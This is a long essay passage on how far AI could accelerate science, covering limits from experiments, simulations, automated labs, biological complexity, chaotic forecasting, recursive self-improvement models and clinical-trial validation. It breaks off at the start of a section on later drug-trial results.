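Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while one image holds megabytes. But most of those megabytes describe the apple, the light and the camera, which the reasoner also has to work out. It might well write down Einstein's equations as one possibility among many, but it would have no good reason to act on them.

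Yudkowsky's story also depends on more data than its moral suggests. Despite twenty years of thought, the physicists don't realize that their theory needs substantial revision until they see the third picture. They master the aliens' world only after reading papers that report the aliens' own experiments.

Kelly goes too far in the other direction. He mocked a scenario that included solving protein folding in hours, which looks far less absurd now that AlphaFold has been trained on laboratory data. Researchers also don't always have to test a model at the pace of the thing it describes. They can test a climate model on the last hundred years in an afternoon, because the thermometer readings already exist. Kelly's argument rules out instant discovery and makes unbounded progress very hard to believe in, but it is compatible with a tenfold speed-up, so it doesn't justify his telling readers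 that they could "relax" because thinkism doesn't work.

Yudkowsky has since moved partway towards Kelly's view. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares concede that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, and that waiting could become their main bottleneck. They argue that better thinking also reduces the number of tests needed. A good reasoner can find a faster test, run many unreliable ones in parallel, or combine several into one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. It can also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

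Each of these works in some cases. Designing for ten possible answers is practical only if one design can work for all ten, which is easier for a satellite's clock than for a drug. The historical examples are less impressive than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because of better methods, a speed-up of about 1.15 times over the plan.

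They also argue that the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers saw starlight bend around the Sun as Einstein had predicted, added little because general relativity already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. The argument is fair, since Einstein could not have adjusted any number in his theory to match the drift, whereas someone who explained it with an imaginary planet could choose whatever mass was needed. But astronomers had inferred the drift from more than a century of observations, so the example shows good use of old data. The eclipse test came three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory in November 1915. The supplement's figure of eight years counts from 1911, when he had predicted only about half the correct bending and an eclipse measurement would have contradicted him.

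### Choosing the most informative experiment

*Think Twice* claims that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers under ideal conditions. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate explanations is correct. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Ten perfect yes/no tests, each ruling out half the remaining candidates, are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each test takes three months, the search takes two and a half years instead of 125.

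It may even be possible to run all ten tests at once. If the candidates are numbered in binary, with ten digits each, each test can check whether a different digit of the correct candidate's number is a 1. No test depends on the result of another, so ten laboratories can finish the search in three months. This design relaxes the throughput limit and also removes nine of the ten waits.

Real tests make mistakes. The information in a yes/no test that errs with probability p is at most

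1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is what a perfect, evenly split test yields. At an error rate of 10% this comes to 0.53 bits, so the search takes at least 19 tests on average. At 30% it takes at least 84. An even split may not be available either. No laboratory can ask whether the cause of a disease is among some arbitrary set of 500 candidates unless a single experiment happens to treat those 500 differently from the rest. And if the right explanation isn't on the list, the search will confidently arrive at a wrong one.

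Researchers already use software to choose experiments, and Ding describes two established methods. Bayesian optimization looks for the best result, such as the highest yield from a reaction, and picks each experiment by weighing its predicted outcome against the uncertainty of the prediction. Active learning picks the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most. A system called CAMEO combines the two by first using measurements to map the phases of a material and then searching the map for the best properties.

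Making a research programme more efficient can also hide its mistakes. DeBardeleben warns that every project in a portfolio may look reasonable while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. He suggests that facilities reserve some time for experiments that could overturn shared assumptions, even though these will usually look like a poor use of it.

### Simulations and old data

A simulation replaces slow measurements with fast calculations, which helps with all three limits as long as the calculations are right. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters, not as substitutes for experiments. Simulations are often only rough approximations of the real process, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in the simulation but fail in reality.

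The value of a filter depends on its errors. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 molecules work. A laboratory that tests at random finds one for every 1,000 tests. A filter that keeps 90% of the good molecules and 1% of the bad ones leaves 9 good and about 100 bad, so the laboratory needs about 12 tests for each success. A filter that keeps half of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones leaves 5 good and about 2,000 bad, so the laboratory needs about 400 tests for each success and never tests half of the molecules that would have worked. Ding cites a protein-design study in which a substantial proportion of the designs that passed an AlphaFold 3 screen were false positives. Ding also cites other research in which unreliable cheap tests increased the total cost of a search.

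Simulations reduce the number of experiments needed per discovery, but not to zero, because improving the simulations takes more measurements. They help least in unexplored areas, where nobody has the measurements to check them against.

Old data are available immediately, and they may be the only way to study a specimen that no longer exists. Ding cites Kozlov and colleagues, who used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass-spectrometry records, which contain the masses of the molecules in a sample. The researchers found reactions that nobody had noticed at the time and confirmed some of them with new experiments. Yudkowsky is right in this respect, because the evidence for these reactions was already in the archive.

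But researchers collected those records for other purposes, and records of what happened often can't show what caused it. If patients who took a certain drug lived longer, the drug may have helped them, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. More records of the same kind make the correlation more precise but don't resolve the ambiguity. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AI systems should use old data to discard weak hypotheses, and that establishing causes generally requires someone to intervene and see what changes. In medicine this usually means a clinical trial.

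### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments, and in the most advanced ones software also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last. The 2025 review by Hebenstreit and colleagues includes several comparisons with ordinary laboratory practice besides the robotic chemist:

| Task | Ordinary practice | Automated | Gain | Limit relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
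| Sintering (heating a powder until it fuses) | 2–6 hours | 10 minutes | 12–36× | Latency |
| Isolating microbial colonies | Under 100 an hour (implied by the gain) | 2,000 an hour | Over 20× | Throughput |
| Making a set of 20 nerve-targeting compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7× | Throughput |

The speedups vary widely, and the largest are for single repetitive steps. In making a set of 20 compounds, which is closer to a complete task, the robots saved two days out of five. Only the sintering result shortens a wait imposed by the material itself. It also shows that a duration that looks fixed by nature may depend on the method, so estimates of how much time can't be compressed can be too high. The developers made these comparisons themselves, on tasks that suited their machines, and none measures how much sooner a discovery arrived.

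A robot that works through the night reduces the time between experiments, which helps even when they have to run in sequence. If a person needs a day to set up a one-hour experiment, read the results and plan the next one, automation could make the cycle more than ten times faster. Saving that day makes almost no difference when the experiment runs for three months. Automation also can't make supernovae or rare specimens more common. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardized, and least where research depends on field campaigns, large facilities or unique observations.

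Speed also makes instrument faults more harmful. When the same instrument produces the data in every round and software uses those data to choose the next round, a fault biases the whole search. Ding points out that repeating the experiment on the same equipment may reproduce the fault, and suggests that laboratories with different equipment check one another's results.

### Data that never reach anyone else

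Researchers also lose data they already have. In *Scaling Science*, a November 2026 paper, Ding calls this the "scientific memory wall". The name comes from computer design, where processors improved in speed much faster than the memory that supplies them with data. Similarly, AI systems are getting better at analysing evidence, but much of that evidence stays in laboratory notebooks, appears only after long delays, or is recorded in prose that software has trouble using.

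Ding gives evidence that the losses aren't random. Franco and colleagues followed completed social science experiments and found that many researchers whose experiments showed no effect never submitted the results for publication. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues showed that omitting failed chemical reactions affects what a model learns about which reactions work. If only successes reach the literature, other laboratories repeat the failures, and an AI trained on the literature has few examples of what doesn't work.

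He also cites an experiment in growing crystals from hot water solutions. A model trained on old laboratory records, including the failures, recommended conditions that succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose. This shows that archived records are useful, but not how much the failures contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the model with one trained on the successes alone.

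Ding proposes a network of laboratories that automatically records every trial in a form software can read and shares it as soon as it passes a quality check. In his hypothetical example, a battery laboratory rejects a molecule because too little of it dissolves. An AI finds from the record that the molecule passes electrons back and forth reliably, and suggests it to a laboratory building a glucose sensor. The sensor needs much less of the molecule, so the second laboratory can use it instead of searching for one itself.

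Ding doesn't estimate how much usable data science loses, so the size of the possible gain is unknown. If half of all useful results never reach anyone else, sharing everything would at most double the supply, and if 90% are lost, it would at most multiply the supply by ten. Either gain would happen only once, because after that researchers could share only new measurements. Publishing results sooner would also shorten each turn of the research loop, by months in fields where researchers wait for the journal article, but it wouldn't shorten the experiments.

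Incentives may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Journals and patent offices reward positive results, so a laboratory that documents its failures mostly helps its competitors. Ding considers paying laboratories for failed trials, but expects that some would then submit many cheap, pointless ones. He would prefer the price to depend on later demand for the data. But buyers can't tell what a record is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have less reason to pay, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified.

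## Why complex systems resist understanding

Even if every laboratory shared all its data, researchers would still have to make sense of it. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that this gets harder as a science advances. Their main example was the human brain, and they were responding to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045.

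### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves argued that running today's software on faster computers doesn't make it intelligent. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they thought people could get intelligent software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

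They thought understanding would come too slowly because neuroscience had only begun to explain human cognition. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they contrasted exponential progress with real research, where "unpredictable flashes of insight" interrupt slow laboratory work and new theories sometimes overturn what researchers thought was settled. They also described a "complexity brake", in which researchers need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. A computer chip has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so an engineer needs to understand only one to understand the rest. They wrote that evolution and environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, and that closer inspection keeps revealing more variation.

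Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* presents the argument that copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows structure and not function, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how it flies. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports this argument. Biologists published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still couldn't predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone.

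Copying a brain requires knowing which details matter, even if, as Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, a sufficiently detailed copy would think whether or not anyone knew how. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam describes an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons that ran about 600 times slower than real time. Its neurons had no receptors for drugs to act on, so it couldn't show what an antidepressant does. Naam concedes that engineers simulate bridges without simulating every molecule, and that brains may allow similar shortcuts, but he thinks people will learn which shortcuts are safe only by trying them.

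The weakest part of the argument is its claim about speed. As AI Impacts observes, Allen and Greaves offered only qualitative evidence, and descriptions like "slow" and "far to go" are too vague to predict whether a field will reach its goal by a given date. The complexity brake also doesn't imply a stall by itself. When each level of understanding takes twice as much work as the last, progress stays steady if researchers' capacity doubles over the same period, and speeds up if it quadruples.

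### Kurzweil's reply

Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's work until they don't. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. He repeated his point that when one technology reaches its limits, a new one takes over. He compared his law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sided with Allen, objected that Kurzweil was inferring from the difficult problems people had solved that they would solve the rest.

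Kurzweil's reply about the brain was more specific. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that the brain's design information takes up only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns on a huge scale, including about a billion pattern-recognizing mechanisms in the cortex, its outer layer. He granted that learning adds information, but said that AI systems can learn too.

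This refutes the literal claim that evolution produced every circuit separately. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the brain's circuitry repeats. Ohmae and Ohmae (2024) describe the circuits of the neocortex and the cerebellum as uniform, despite their range of functions. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the repeated computation would be, and that gene activity differs across the cortex.

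A system with a short description can still be very hard to understand. How the genome becomes a body depends heavily on the cells that interpret it and on the laws of chemistry. A typical protein's sequence has only a few hundred letters, yet for half a century biologists had no reliable way to compute the protein's shape from it. In 1950, Alan Turing described a program he had written that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any 16-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Kurzweil's figure limits the size of the brain's design but is little help in estimating how long it would take to work out what the design does.

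### Intelligence without a theory of the brain

AI has since advanced mainly through systems built from scratch. Engineers borrowed the rough idea of an artificial neuron from biology, but large language models got their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, not from a detailed theory of the cortex. Developers still can't explain in detail how these models work. Allen and Greaves had written that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but that premise now looks wrong.

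Others who stressed the brain's complexity were more careful. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) argued that the brain is complex but conceded that much simpler artificial networks could be hugely disruptive. *Computational diversity* found little evidence that uniform systems could capture language, though stacks of nearly identical network layers now handle language well.

The engineers mostly avoided the complexity brake rather than overcoming it. They could use any design that worked, just as the inventors of the aeroplane didn't have to copy a bird. Doctors don't have that freedom, because they have to treat the body that evolution produced. The complexity brake therefore remains a serious argument in fields that try to understand or alter existing systems, including most of biology and medicine.

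The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, extended the argument to cancer and to every disease that combines genetic and environmental causes. He gave no measurements, and diseases differ greatly in how complex their causes are. A change in a single letter of one gene causes sickle-cell disease, and researchers had identified the resulting fault in the protein by the late 1950s. Type 2 diabetes involves diet, exercise and hundreds of places in the genome, most of which contribute very little. Even when the cause is known, a treatment can take decades to develop. Regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease only in 2023.

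Sometimes a new theory makes a field simpler. One of Kling's readers pointed out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both can be right, because a theory can explain known facts with fewer rules while raising many new questions. If a machine found such theories more often, complexity would slow progress less, but nobody knows how many remain to be found in biology.

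### Counting interactions

A list of parts doesn't explain a system if the effect of one part depends on the others. From n genes, one can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. The last column shows how long a laboratory would need if it tested a million combinations a day:

| Combination | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single genes | 20,000 | Under half an hour |
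| Pairs | 200 million | 200 days |
| Triples | 1.33 trillion | 3,650 years |
| Quadruples | 6.7 quadrillion | 18 million years |

The laboratory would have to work about 6,700 times faster to test all the triples in the time it needed for the pairs. Its tests would also have to be far more accurate. If none of the 200 million pairs interacted and each test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, the laboratory would report about 10 million interactions.

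Most combinations probably don't matter. Costanzo and colleagues (2016) grew more than 23 million yeast strains, each with changes to two genes, and found interactions in about 900,000 of them, or 4%. Testing every combination is therefore wasteful, but a very large number of interactions still need explaining. Kuzmin and colleagues (2018) estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-way interactions as two-way ones.

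If a single combination of three genes caused a disease, a search that halved the possible combinations each time would need only 41 perfect tests to find it. But each test could require disabling thousands of genes at once, which would kill the cell regardless of which combination was responsible.

A system with many interactions can still be easy to predict. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet engineers can describe it with only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Averages work because the molecules are nearly interchangeable. Because genes are not interchangeable in this way, Kurzweil's comparison with thermodynamics is little help in understanding a cell.

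### Chaos and the two-week limit

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error δ, which grows to δe^(λt) after a time t, and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ. Setting δe^(λT) = Δ gives the length of the useful forecast:

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

Measuring the starting conditions k times more accurately cuts the initial error from δ to δ/k, which extends the forecast by ln(k)/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, so measuring ten times more accurately adds 6.6 days and measuring 100 times more accurately adds 13.3.

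Halving the random error adds only two days to a weather forecast and takes four times as much data, so forecasters would have to quadruple their data every year to gain two days a year. In practice, useful forecasts have lengthened by about one day per decade, over a period in which supercomputers became more than a million times faster.

In this formula, forecasts can always get longer at a price. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may impose a firm limit, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. In a simple version of his argument, an error in small swirls of air spreads to swirls twice their size, then to swirls twice as large again. Each step down in size takes about 0.63 times as long as the one above it. If the last and largest step takes five days, the total is

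5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Better measurements remove errors at larger scales first, then at smaller ones, but the gains in weather forecast length shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 13.5 days. Lorenz's own estimate of the limit was a little over two weeks, and later work with physical models of the atmosphere gave similar results.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that learned to forecast from past weather. For forecasts throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions to reduce GraphCast's later errors. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

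However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. Selz and Craig (2023) had already found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, which Lorenz's limit depends on. A model without that growth can't show whether the real atmosphere has it. The experiment makes the two-week figure less certain but doesn't overturn it.

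Learned models have reduced the computation needed for forecasts. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that Google's NeuralGCM matches the 10–15-day forecasts of traditional models with far less computation. Forecasters can therefore run many forecasts from slightly different starting points to estimate the probability of each outcome. Climate scientists can also predict averages over decades without knowing the weather on any particular day.

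Not every complex system is chaotic. The body counteracts many disturbances, such as changes in temperature, so they shrink. Where disturbances do grow, people can sometimes correct them while they are small. Gwern Branwen quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who expected to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Control needs only short-term forecasts, but it also requires knowing how the system responds to intervention.

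### Does each better mind get harder to design?

In early 2014, Naam argued that machines would not improve themselves as rapidly as Good had imagined, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. In chemistry, his example, nobody had solved the exact equations for systems of more than a few electrons, even though computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. Even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the system doubles in size.

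If designing intelligence were like that, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and all the gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

His figures follow from a simple model. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to Iᵃ, and that a designer works at a rate proportional to its own intelligence. With a = 2, a team of intelligence 1 needs 4 units of work to build an AI of intelligence 2. That AI can do 8 units in the same time, enough to reach √8 = 2.83, a gain of 41%. Its successor can do 11.3 units and reach 3.36, a gain of 19%. In general, each mind of intelligence I designs one of intelligence 2I^(1/a), and the gains shrink towards zero as I approaches 2^(a/(a − 1)). The ceiling depends strongly on a:

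| a | Ceiling, as a multiple of the team's intelligence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Naam concluded that takeoff happens only if the difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. But with a = 1.1, growth ends only after the machines have become about 2,000 times as intelligent as the team. Nobody has measured a, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence on which to measure it. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilizations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

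Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, identified a more basic problem, which is that Naam gave every generation the same amount of computation. With a = 2, intelligence can keep doubling if each generation gets twice as much computing power or time as the one before. Even on fixed hardware, there is no ceiling if the AI can keep adding to the work already done. I² then grows at a rate proportional to I, so 2I × dI/dt = cI, where c is a constant, and dI/dt = c/2. Intelligence keeps rising forever at a constant rate, without accelerating. For a between 1 and 2, it would keep accelerating.

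Naam's own example supports this. He noted that Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, without any sudden takeoff, because each doubling took roughly the same time. That is good evidence against an explosion, but decades of doublings are far more than his formula allows when a = 2. The formula leaves out the fact that Intel kept getting more money, people and machines. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such calculations also omit the time each generation takes. Naam returned to the dispute in 2026 with data from AI laboratories.

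Gwern also rejected the argument that machines must be weak because some problems are hard to compute. Results in complexity theory, which studies how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, often concern exact answers in the worst case. One example is the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes, and every known exact method becomes impractically slow in the worst case as the list grows. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

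Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculated from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Both players face the same difficulty in searching through possible moves, but this doesn't prevent the program from winning.

This refutes the claim that complexity theory keeps AI from becoming much more capable than people, but it doesn't show that approximation will work for every problem. A nearly correct password, for example, is useless. Mathematicians can also calculate how far a route is from the best possible one, but nobody can do that for a drug. When no such calculation is possible, researchers have to measure how good each approximation is, and they can go only as fast as the experiments allow.

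### Can prediction replace understanding?

AlphaFold is the best example of an approximation that was good enough. It predicts the shapes of many proteins without solving the exact equations for their atoms or giving people a simple theory of folding. If machines could do the same for cells, organs and diseases, scientists might not need to understand them. Channing and Ghosh object that a model can predict how strongly a protein binds to another molecule without revealing which interactions are responsible. They define scientific discovery as producing explanations, so prediction alone doesn't count, but a patient who needs a drug that binds can benefit from it without an explanation.

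The stronger objection concerns cases unlike those a model has seen. Channing and Ghosh cite a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't match Newton's law of gravitation. They then used software to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces. The software produced a nonsensical formula, and the result changed with the sample of solar systems.

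This hardly matters for predicting the next point on a familiar orbit. But suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would just escape. A model that has learned only the usual shapes of orbits could not reliably predict this. Channing and Ghosh describe the same danger in climate science, where a model that has learned the seasonal pattern of rainfall may fail once the climate changes.

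Despite Vafa's result, machines can sometimes find such laws. Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a different kind of network on about 30 years of real movements in the solar system, then used formula-searching software to recover Newton's law of gravity from the trained network. They had built some physics into the network, including Newton's laws of motion. Accurate prediction can therefore lead to understanding but doesn't guarantee it, and knowing in advance what form the answer should take may help a great deal.

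Accurate predictions about a complex system do not guarantee that an intervention based on them will work. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so HDL helps to predict them. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL and tested the drug in a trial of about 15,000 patients. HDL rose by 72%, but so many more patients died on the drug than in the comparison group that Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may explain some of the harm, but later drugs that raised HDL also fell far short of the benefit the correlation had suggested. The correlation was accurate for untreated people, but raising HDL with a drug changed the conditions under which it held.

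Prediction can replace understanding when new cases resemble the old ones and mistakes are easy to detect, as when a laboratory checks a predicted protein shape. Doctors can also use a treatment that nobody understands if they have seen what it does to patients. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. But without a theory that applies to new conditions, researchers can infer little about the next drug from success with the last one, and they have to test each new intervention directly.

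## How long it takes to establish that a result is true

Tests can give wrong results, so one favourable result seldom settles whether a treatment works or a theory is true. Validation usually takes repeated tests, larger samples and scrutiny by people who had no part in the original research. Cory-Wright argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that AI can now propose explanations faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer reviewers can check them. The need for checking slows progress far more in some fields than in others. Showing that a drug is safe and effective can take ten years, while a computer can check some very long mathematical proofs in half an hour.

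### When most positive results are false

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their test detects 80% of real effects (its power) and reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none (its false-positive rate). It detects 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly supports 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, the same test gives 8 correct positives and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of positive results are correct.

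In general, if a share π of the hypotheses is true, the probability that a positive result is right is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)).

The quality of the test is the same in every row of this table:

| Share of hypotheses that are true | One positive result is right | Two independent positive results are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% |
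| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used similar reasoning in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. Ten years later, a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97 had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did.

Making hypotheses easier to generate worsens this problem if the extra ones are less likely to be true than those people would have tested anyway. Suppose that 10 of a team's 100 ideas are true, and that an AI adds 900 ideas, of which another 10 are true. Testing all 1,000 gives 16 correct positives instead of 8, but raises the number of false positives from about 5 to 49. The chance that any given positive result is right therefore falls from 64% to 25%. An AI with good judgement could raise that chance by proposing fewer, better ideas.

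Researchers can also repeat the test on every positive result, which works as long as the repeat doesn't share the faults of the original. The number of tests this takes depends on what share of the hypotheses are true. When one in ten is true, 1,000 first tests and 125 repeats confirm 64 true hypotheses, or one for every 18 tests. When one in a hundred is true, each confirmed true hypothesis takes about 165 tests.

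Automated laboratories can also make mistakes quickly. In 2023, a team in Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the X-ray data concluded a few months later that it had made no new materials, mainly because the software had misidentified known, disordered compounds as new, ordered ones. The Berkeley team defended its work, and the dispute lasted much longer than the experiments.

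### The backlog

If 1,000 claims arrive each month and laboratories can check 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month. After a year, 10,800 claims are unchecked, and a new claim would wait nine years if laboratories checked claims in order.

Delays become serious even before claims arrive as fast as a laboratory can check them. In the simplest model of a queue, claims arrive at random and checks vary randomly in length. If a is the average number of claims that arrive in a given period and c is the average number of checks the laboratory can finish in that period, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(1 − a/c) times the average length of a check. At half capacity, a verdict takes on average twice as long as the check itself. At 90% of capacity it takes ten times as long, and at 99% a hundred times.

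Tomašev and colleagues warn that automating the generation of ideas without expanding laboratories would only move the backlog to experiments. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but confirming one takes a lot of computation, and then someone has to make the crystal and measure it. When Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals in 2023, other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently.

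Laboratories can test the most promising claims and ignore the rest. A long backlog then does no harm by itself, but the results depend on how well the claims are ranked. A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay suggested checking the ranking by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones and comparing how often each group succeeds.

Ranking results well before checking them makes each check more productive but, as with scarce instruments, that gain stops growing once every check succeeds. For progress to keep accelerating, checking also has to keep getting faster.

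Some checks can get much faster. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company removed much of the waiting between steps by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. However, an experiment that ends within a day can't show an effect that takes months to appear, and it provides little evidence of what the drug does in people.

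### Why trials need so many patients

Many useful treatments make only a modest difference. Suppose that 10% of patients have a heart attack within five years, and that a new drug would cut this to 8%. A trial compares two groups, or arms, of n patients each. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the variance of the difference between the observed rates is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

The standard error is the square root of this. At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. For the trial to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

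n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a fall in the event rate from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each arm (7.84 × 0.1636/0.0004), assuming 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. The sponsor has to recruit about 6,400 people and then follow them for five years.

The number of patients needed depends strongly on how well the drug works. A trial would need about 13,500 patients in each arm if the drug cut the rate only to 9%, but about 430 if it cut the rate to 5%. Sponsors can also shorten a trial by enrolling more patients. After six months, only about 1% of untreated patients would have had a heart attack, compared with 0.8% of those on the drug, so a six-month trial would need about 35,000 patients in each arm to detect the difference. Even then, it would fail if the drug took a year to start working.

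Volunteers are scarce, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that trouble recruiting or keeping them often delays trials or ends them early. They expect AI to make this harder in one respect, because treatments for narrower groups of patients divide the same volunteers among more trials. If 2,000 people with a disease join trials each year, recruiting 6,400 for one trial takes a little over three years. If the disease has ten equally common subtypes, each needing its own drug, recruiting 6,400 for each trial takes 32 years. But a drug aimed at the right subtype may also work much better. If it halves the rate of heart attacks, the trial needs only about 860 people, and recruitment takes a little over four years.

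Past success also makes trials harder, because a new drug usually has to improve on existing ones. If standard treatment keeps the rate to 8%, a trial of a drug that lowers it by a further fifth, to 6.4%, needs about 4,100 patients in each arm.

### Ten years from first patient to approval

The American trade association BIO and two data companies tracked drugs in development from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Main purpose | Average duration | Share that advanced |
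|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Confirmation in a larger group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Decision on approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

Only 7.9% of the drugs that entered phase 1 were approved, and the whole process took 10.5 years on average. Some failures were commercial, since companies also drop drugs they don't expect to sell.

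These figures imply a limit to what better drug design can achieve. If every drug that entered trials succeeded, the same number of phase 1 trials would yield about 13 times as many approved drugs. That increase could happen only once, and each drug would still spend years in trials.

So far, AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase 1 trials and less clearly so in phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, a sample so small that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, and phase 2 is the first serious test of whether it acts on the right part of the disease. AI may be better at designing molecules than at choosing which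 part of a disease to target.

Later results are mixed:

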